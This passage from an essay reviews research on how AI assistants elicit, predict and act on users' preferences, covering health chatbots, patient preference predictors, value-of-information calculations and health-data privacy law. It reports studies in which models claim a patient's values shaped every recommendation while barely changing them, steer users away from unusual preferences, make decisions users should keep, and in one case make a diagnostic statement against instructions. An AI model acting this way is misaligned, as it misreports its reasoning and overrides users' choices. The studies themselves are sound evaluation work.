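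This calculation needs a list of features and a formula for the user's preferences. A language model can instead read examples of the decisions ahead and identify which preferences are still unknown. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes one such system, CLIPR. It starts with a few requests that have several acceptable responses, such as a request for something to drink with a sandwich. The model lists how the responses differ, such as in temperature or sweetness, crosses off the differences the user has already settled, and asks about one of the others. When it judges that it has enough information, or reaches its limit on questions, it turns the answers into a short list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold".

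Working from examples keeps the model from asking about things that never affect a decision. An assistant that books appointments could see that the available slots differ in travel time, waiting time and time of day, and ask only about those.

CLIPR asks the user again only if its decisions go wrong more often than usual. It keeps a revised rule only if it does at least as well as the old one on decisions the user has already judged. This offers some protection against careless answers. When a simulated user gave deliberately misleading answers, CLIPR accepted only eight of 33 proposed revisions.

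Hyk and Saisubramanian also tested CLIPR with 30 people aged 18 to 30, on decisions about food and drink. After asking up to five questions, CLIPR chose the option the person preferred in 84% of scenarios similar to its examples. The figure was 70% for a method that asks questions but keeps the raw conversation instead of writing rules, and 61% for one that learns from corrections. In less familiar scenarios, the figures were 87%, 85% and 81%, and CLIPR's lead over the method that keeps the raw conversation was not statistically significant.

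Nearly all participants agreed that the rules described their preferences accurately. Their agreement is weaker evidence than the choices, since people often approve whatever they are shown, as they did with the preset sliders in the pilot by Schneider and colleagues. The rules also don't include prices, so an assistant can't determine from a rule that the user likes to eat on time whether €10 is enough to make them wait.

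### Health assistants that ask before they answer

In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google tested whether people want a health chatbot to ask them questions. They developed a chatbot that does this, Wayfinding AI, and 130 American adults used both Wayfinding AI and an ordinary Gemini model for a health question of their own. Wayfinding AI asked a specific clarifying question in its first reply in 88% of conversations, compared with 8% for Gemini.

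Participants found Wayfinding AI more helpful and better tailored to their situation than the system it was compared with, but had no clear preference for which to use next time. In an earlier round of interviews, eight of ten people preferred a version that asked questions for several turns before giving any answer.

But people have to notice the questions. Another early version put questions in the middle or at the end of long answers, and only one of ten participants answered them directly. One participant thought they were rhetorical. The final version put its questions in a separate column, which may explain part of its success. An assistant that asks about drowsiness below four paragraphs on painkillers may get no reply, and it shouldn't treat that silence as consent.

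The questions in this study were mostly about facts, such as whether the person had recently had an infection or surgery. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations*, Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues (2026) tested a voice agent for emergency departments that asks about values instead. The 55 patients who tried it had an average age of 74. The agent's five main questions include "What does a good day look like for you?" and one about what would be most important if time became short.

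Conversations lasted four and a half minutes on average, and 49 patients completed theirs. Patients rated how well they felt heard and understood on a five-point scale, giving the agent 4.25 and their doctors 4.49. The difference was not statistically significant, though a study of this size could easily miss a real one.

The failures were few but serious for such a conversation. The agent made a diagnostic statement to one patient against its instructions, and it kept repeating a question in two other conversations. When some patients became tearful, it told them "I completely understand", a phrase clinicians learn to avoid because they haven't had the patient's experience. Rahman and colleagues traced the technical failures to how the software stored the conversation, and saw no more of them after a fix.

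Five minutes is reasonable to spend on decisions about serious illness, and open questions don't steer patients toward an answer. But a patient's answer that a good day includes gardening doesn't show an assistant how much pain they would accept to stay alert. The study also didn't test whether patients would give the same answers a week later, or whether the answers changed their care.

Ordinary assistants have only recently begun to ask users many questions. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 500 requests that each lacked crucial information, and scored how well the models asked for it. The average was 24 out of 100, and 12 of the older models scored below 10. The newest models in the test, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62 and 81.

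### A starting guess that choices can correct

Before the user has answered anything, the assistant has to start from some estimate. A model's default valuation is risky as a final answer, but it may be useful as a first guess that the user's own choices can correct. To test this, Arcanjo and colleagues had a language model state a person's trade-offs in ordinary units, such as how many Swiss francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. A program then converted the answers into the weights of a choice model, the kind that researchers use to analyse discrete choice experiments:

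weight of a minute = weight of a franc × (value of an hour / 60)

If each extra franc lowers an option's score by 1 and the traveller would pay 30 francs to save an hour, each extra minute lowers the score by 0.5. The program uses each such weight as the centre of a bell curve and shifts the curve after each choice it records. If the curve is narrow, it barely moves, which is right only if the starting weight was a good guess.

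The researchers also asked the model for a plausible range around each guess, but the ranges were far too narrow. They had to be about 16 times as wide before the program learned as fast as it did with a single broad curve, so the researchers used that curve for everyone.

They then predicted the choices of 100 people in each of seven datasets. The table shows how often the predictions were right in five of the datasets, before the program had seen any of the person's choices. In the last column, the starting point combines the person's profile with a survey of other people facing the same choices.

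| Choices between | No guess | Model's guess | Model's guess with profile | Survey of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss trains and cars | 25.8% | 55.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% |
| Ways to travel in London | 21.6% | 46.8% | 61.9% | 78.3% |
| Cars in the US | 33.6% | 56.5% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| Beers | 35.1% | 40.6% | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 65.9% | 62.7% | 74.5% |

The gains for travel are overstated, because the "no guess" method did worse there than choosing at random. Using the model's guess still worked better than using no guess in every dataset. The person's age, income and other details improved the guess for travel and beer but not for cars or credit cards. Most of the benefit came from what the model had learned about the kind of choice, which fits the earlier British finding that people's characteristics explain little of the variation in their health preferences.

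Arcanjo and colleagues also calculated how many people one would have to survey to match the model's guess. Matching its accuracy took about six people or fewer in every dataset except beer, where it took about 65. In three datasets, once a single choice had been observed, predictions that started from the guess were no more accurate than predictions that started without one. There is no survey of what avoiding an hour's hunger is worth to people, so even a guess as accurate as a six-person survey would be useful. But none of the seven datasets involves pain, fatigue or hunger, so we don't know whether the guess would be that good.

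An assistant could also show a language model the user's past choices and have it predict the next one, without a choice model. This seems to work less well. In the same seven datasets, it was up to 18 percentage points less accurate than updating the guess with a choice model, and never significantly better. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney. The models' predictions of that person's other decisions hardly improved, while a small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions got 76% to 82% right.

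*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues) reports somewhat better results. GPT-4 correctly predicted 53% of patients' choices between two cancer treatments after seeing five other choices by the same patient, which is barely above chance, 64% after ten and about 70% after 28. The 50 patients were synthetic, generated from real patients' survey answers, and may have been easier or harder to predict than real ones. GPT-4 is also an old model, and current ones may learn more from a few examples. Until someone shows that they do, it makes sense to use a language model for the conversation and the first guess, and a statistical model to learn from the answers.

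### Guessing for patients who can't answer

When a patient can't say what treatment they want, relatives try to decide as the patient would have. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) notes that relatives often guess wrong and that many find the responsibility very stressful.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tested whether a statistical model could predict a person's treatment preference better than their partner could. The researchers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to train three models to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One used only demographic data, one used information likely to be in a medical record, and one also used what the person had said about their preferences. All three were more accurate than the people's own partners,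 and the best accuracy was 70.6%.

That accuracy is similar to what other studies have found for relatives, and to GPT-4's result with the synthetic cancer patients. Its value depends partly on how evenly opinion is divided. If 65% of people wanted resuscitation, assuming that everyone did would be right 65% of the time. A model that is right for 70% of patients is wrong about the wishes of the other 30%, and those errors could decide whether a patient lives or dies.

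Some critics argue that relying on such predictors, even accurate ones, doesn't respect what the individual patient cared about, because the forecasts are based on other people of the same age and sex. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a "personalised patient preference predictor", or P4, a language model trained further on data about the individual, such as their own writing. They describe it as a kind of digital psychological twin. Starke and Jox, two critics of the proposal, doubted that language models were consistent enough for this, and later helped to develop the Swiss predictor, which used other methods.

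As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not yet finished and formally tested a detailed prototype. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. This figure is hard to compare with the Swiss result, and it can come from as few as 15 comparisons (13 of 15). The system also shows users the values behind each recommendation, and people who see good reasons for an answer may come to agree with it. A stricter test would record each person's decision before they see the prediction.

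Even a strict test can't check predictions in the cases that matter most. A patient who has lost the capacity to decide can't confirm the prediction, and one who recovers may have changed their mind because of the illness. Earp and colleagues suggest giving hypothetical cases to people who can still decide, then comparing their answers with predictions made by relatives and by software. This seems the best method available, although it assumes that people would actually choose what they say they would, and they often choose differently when the choice is real.

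*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* questions whether training a model on someone's messages would help at all in predicting their medical choices, since the training teaches it to write like them. If the person once wrote about treatments or the risks they would take, the model may well reproduce this. If they never did, their style of writing gives no good reason to trust the prediction. Similarly, an assistant that reads a user's messages can treat "I get a migraine if I skip lunch" as useful evidence about a late dinner, but not messages about football, however many there are.

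Funer and Hempeler (2026) want more investment in digital tools that help people record their wishes while they can. Recording wishes suits an assistant better than predicting them, since most of its users can answer a question. If an offer arrives while a user is asleep or in surgery, the assistant can rely on a prediction until the user is able to answer.

### From a stated preference to a different recommendation

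An assistant can know a preference and still not act on it. The physician Sanjay Basu tested this in *The Value Sensitivity Gap* with two cases, a cancer patient on chemotherapy and a patient with chest discomfort. He added one statement at a time to each case, for instance that quality of life matters more to the patient than length of life. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 then recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was, from 1 to 5. The sensitivity index compares this rating with the one the model gave when the patient had stated no preference:

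index = size of the change in rating / 4

The four models acknowledged every preference, but their average index ranged from 0.13 for Gemini to 0.27 for DeepSeek, a change of about half a point to one point on the five-point scale. When Basu could say in advance which way a preference should move the rating, DeepSeek always moved it that way and Gemini did so 62.5% of the time.

A low index isn't always a failure. Gemini and Claude started from an average rating of 2, so for a patient who wanted gentler treatment they could lower it by only one point, which gives an index of 0.25. Some preferences also shouldn't change the recommendation, because one treatment is better whatever the patient values. The experiment was small, with a single run of each version, and the models rated their own recommendations. Still, three of the models reported that the patient's values had influenced every recommendation,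 and DeepSeek reported this for 95%, so users can't rely on such a statement as evidence that their wishes made a difference.

Basu tried several remedies on GPT-5.2 with one of the cases. When the model had to list the patient's values before reasoning, the index fell slightly, from 0.167 to 0.146. When it had to score each treatment on several criteria, weighted by the patient's values, the index rose to 0.229. Neither change was statistically significant.

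Scoring the options works like the painkiller calculation, in which the tablet was worth taking only if the user's weight for exhaustion was below 44. An assistant could leave this arithmetic to ordinary software. If the user's recorded price for an hour's delay is €12, a program that compares offers with that price will always decline €10. The language model would still have to describe the options correctly, for instance by identifying "a short delay" as an hour.

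Recommendations can also change with the wording of a case, even when the patient's situation is the same. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* asked three chatbots whether to treat or just observe brain aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Gemini recommended treatment significantly more often than a team of specialists had when the case was written in the third person, but not when the same case was written in the patient's voice. ChatGPT recommended too much treatment in both versions. Developers should therefore test changes to the user's preference and changes to the wording one at a time.

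Assistants may be especially likely to steer users away from unusual preferences. In another part of their benchmark, Sturgeon and colleagues simulated users who cared about something odd, such as palindromes, and would give up money for it. They scored whether each model accepted this preference or steered the user back towards the conventional benefit. The average score was 42 out of 100. Anthropic's models supported users' agency best overall but scored lowest on this part, at 25. A user who turns down €50 to avoid an hour of hunger might seem just as odd to an assistant, although the reason could be that hunger triggers their migraines.

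### What a question is worth

Asking takes up the user's time, so the assistant needs some idea of what an answer is worth. Suppose the user is offered €10 to have dinner late, and the least they would accept is equally likely to be €4 or €20. Accepting without asking leaves them €6 better off in the first case and €10 worse off in the second, an average loss of €2. Refusing gains and loses nothing, so an assistant that can't ask should refuse.

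With a perfectly reliable answer, it could accept only when the price is €4. That gains €6 half the time, so the answer is worth €3. Real answers are less reliable. If the user's answer is right 80% of the time, whichever price is true, the assistant rightly accepts in 40% of cases and wrongly accepts in 10%:

0.4 × €6 − 0.1 × €10 = €1.40

An answer that is right with probability q is worth 8q − 5 euros, which is zero when q is 62.5%. Below that, the assistant does better to ignore the answer and refuse.

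The same formula works for predictions. A prediction that is right 70% of the time, about as often as relatives and the Swiss predictor are, would be worth 60 cents. The choice surveys that Zhang and colleagues reviewed predicted 89% of acceptances but only 52% of refusals. At those rates, a prediction would be worth 27 cents here, because wrongly accepting costs more than wrongly refusing.

Asking is worth €1.40 more than relying on the 70% prediction, or 90 cents more if the user would pay 50 cents to avoid an interruption. If ten similar offers are likely, one answer could be worth €14 before subtracting the 50 cents, provided the user's price doesn't change in the meantime. But if the offer is €30, the assistant should accept whether the user's price is €4 or €20, and if the offer is €3, it should refuse in both cases. Asking is worth nothing when the answer wouldn't change the decision,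 so the assistant should then decide without asking.

This calculation depends on the assistant judging its own uncertainty accurately. If it is sure that the price is between €11 and €13, it will refuse €10 without asking, and a user who would have waited for €4 loses €6. The narrow ranges that Arcanjo and colleagues got from a language model would lead to this mistake. Where data exist, an assistant should base its range on how much real people differ, not on the model's own confidence.

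### When to leave the choice to the user

Instead of asking the user to name a price, the assistant can pass on the offer: "They'll pay €10 if dinner comes at nine instead of eight. Do you want that?" The user can then take into account things the assistant doesn't know, such as a friend who is about to arrive. This is usually better for a single offer when the user is at home with their phone. A general price is more useful when offers come often or the user can't be reached.

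Higher stakes strengthen the case for leaving the choice to the user. Suppose all the sums are 1,000 times as large, and the user is offered €10,000 to put off an operation. An answer that is right 80% of the time is worth €1,400, and a perfect one €3,000. If an evening's thought and a talk with a doctor would bring the user close to the perfect answer, that effort is worth up to €1,600. For the dinner, the same improvement is worth at most €1.60, which few people would spend an evening to gain.

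The averages also don't show how bad a single mistake can be. In one case in ten, an assistant relying on the 80% answer would wrongly accept and cost the user €10,000. Choosing thousands of dinners well can't make up for this, and postponing an operation may be impossible to undo. The user also has to live with the result, which is a reason to let them choose even when they are no better than the assistant at predicting what they will want.

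Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether models leave such decisions to users. In 500 simulated requests, the user asked the model to make an important life decision, said they would act on the answer, and gave a reason for not deciding themselves, such as stress. The average score for leaving the decision to the user was 39 out of 100, with developer averages of 60 for Anthropic, 43 for Google, 30 for Meta, 26 for OpenAI and 18 for xAI. Models typically expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action.

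Another AI model assigned these scores, and it agreed only moderately with human raters. The 25 models date from 2025 or earlier. A low score isn't necessarily a fault, since a stressed person may reasonably want a recommendation and can still ignore it. A low score is more worrying in an assistant that can act, because one that would tell a user which operation to choose might also book it, and the user would then have to cancel the booking to decide for themselves.

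### Questions that shape the answer

An assistant's questions can help create the preferences it records. A suggested price can anchor a user's answer, and words can have a similar effect. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* quotes a warning by Allen, Levy and Wilkinson that language models might subtly steer patients towards certain values while the patients are still working out what matters to them. Sayres and colleagues cite research in which users of an app for skin problems tended to fixate on its example images.

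In one question, CLIPR asked whether the user generally preferred "healthier options" or was more inclined towards "indulgent treats". Few people want to call themselves indulgent, so some may have given the answer that sounded better. An assistant that asks whether the user would "put up with a little drowsiness" or "suffer the pain" makes the same mistake, because the wording makes drowsiness sound milder. A neutral version would describe a drowsy afternoon and a painful one in equal detail, and the assistant could vary which comes first.

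Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, describe personalisation as a loop in which the user's profile guides the agent's actions and the results then refine the profile. If an agent books the cheaper, more tiring journey by default and the user doesn't object, the profile may record a preference for cheap travel that the user never expressed. To prevent this, the assistant could note whether each entry in the profile came from an answer, a free choice or its own guess, and never count silence as a choice. It could also occasionally offer the more comfortable journey to see whether the user takes it.

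### What a stored price can reveal

A record of what someone would pay to avoid hunger, pain or tiring journeys can reveal an illness they have never mentioned. Suppose 5% of users get a migraine when they miss a meal, and half of them would refuse €40 to eat an hour late, compared with 2% of everyone else. Among 1,000 users, 25 who get these migraines and 19 others would refuse. Someone who sees that a user refused can put the chance that the user gets these migraines at 57% instead of 5%.

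A delivery service could learn the lowest offer a user would take without seeing the assistant's records, by raising its offer each week until the assistant accepts. The assistant can make this harder by never naming a minimum and by sending awkward cases to the user. It can also keep the figures on the user's device. Rahman and colleagues ran their voice agent on local hardware because conversations about the end of life contain sensitive health information.

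In the EU, Article 4 of the General Data Protection Regulation defines health data as personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveal information about their health status. Article 9 forbids companies to process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In its 2024 *Lindenapotheke* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the definition broadly enough to cover what customers enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online, even if the medicines need no prescription. A high price for an hour of hunger is weaker evidence about someone's health than an order for medicine, but a company that used that price to infer that a user has migraines would find it hard to argue that the rules don't apply.

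The HIPAA Privacy Rule, the main US federal rule on health privacy, binds health insurers, most healthcare providers and the contractors who handle data for them. It generally doesn't cover a consumer assistant that users choose for themselves, so the same exchange rate can have federal protection in a clinic's own booking system and much less protection in a shopping app. Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers health information that a company infers from other data, and requires consent to collect it for anything beyond the service the person asked for.
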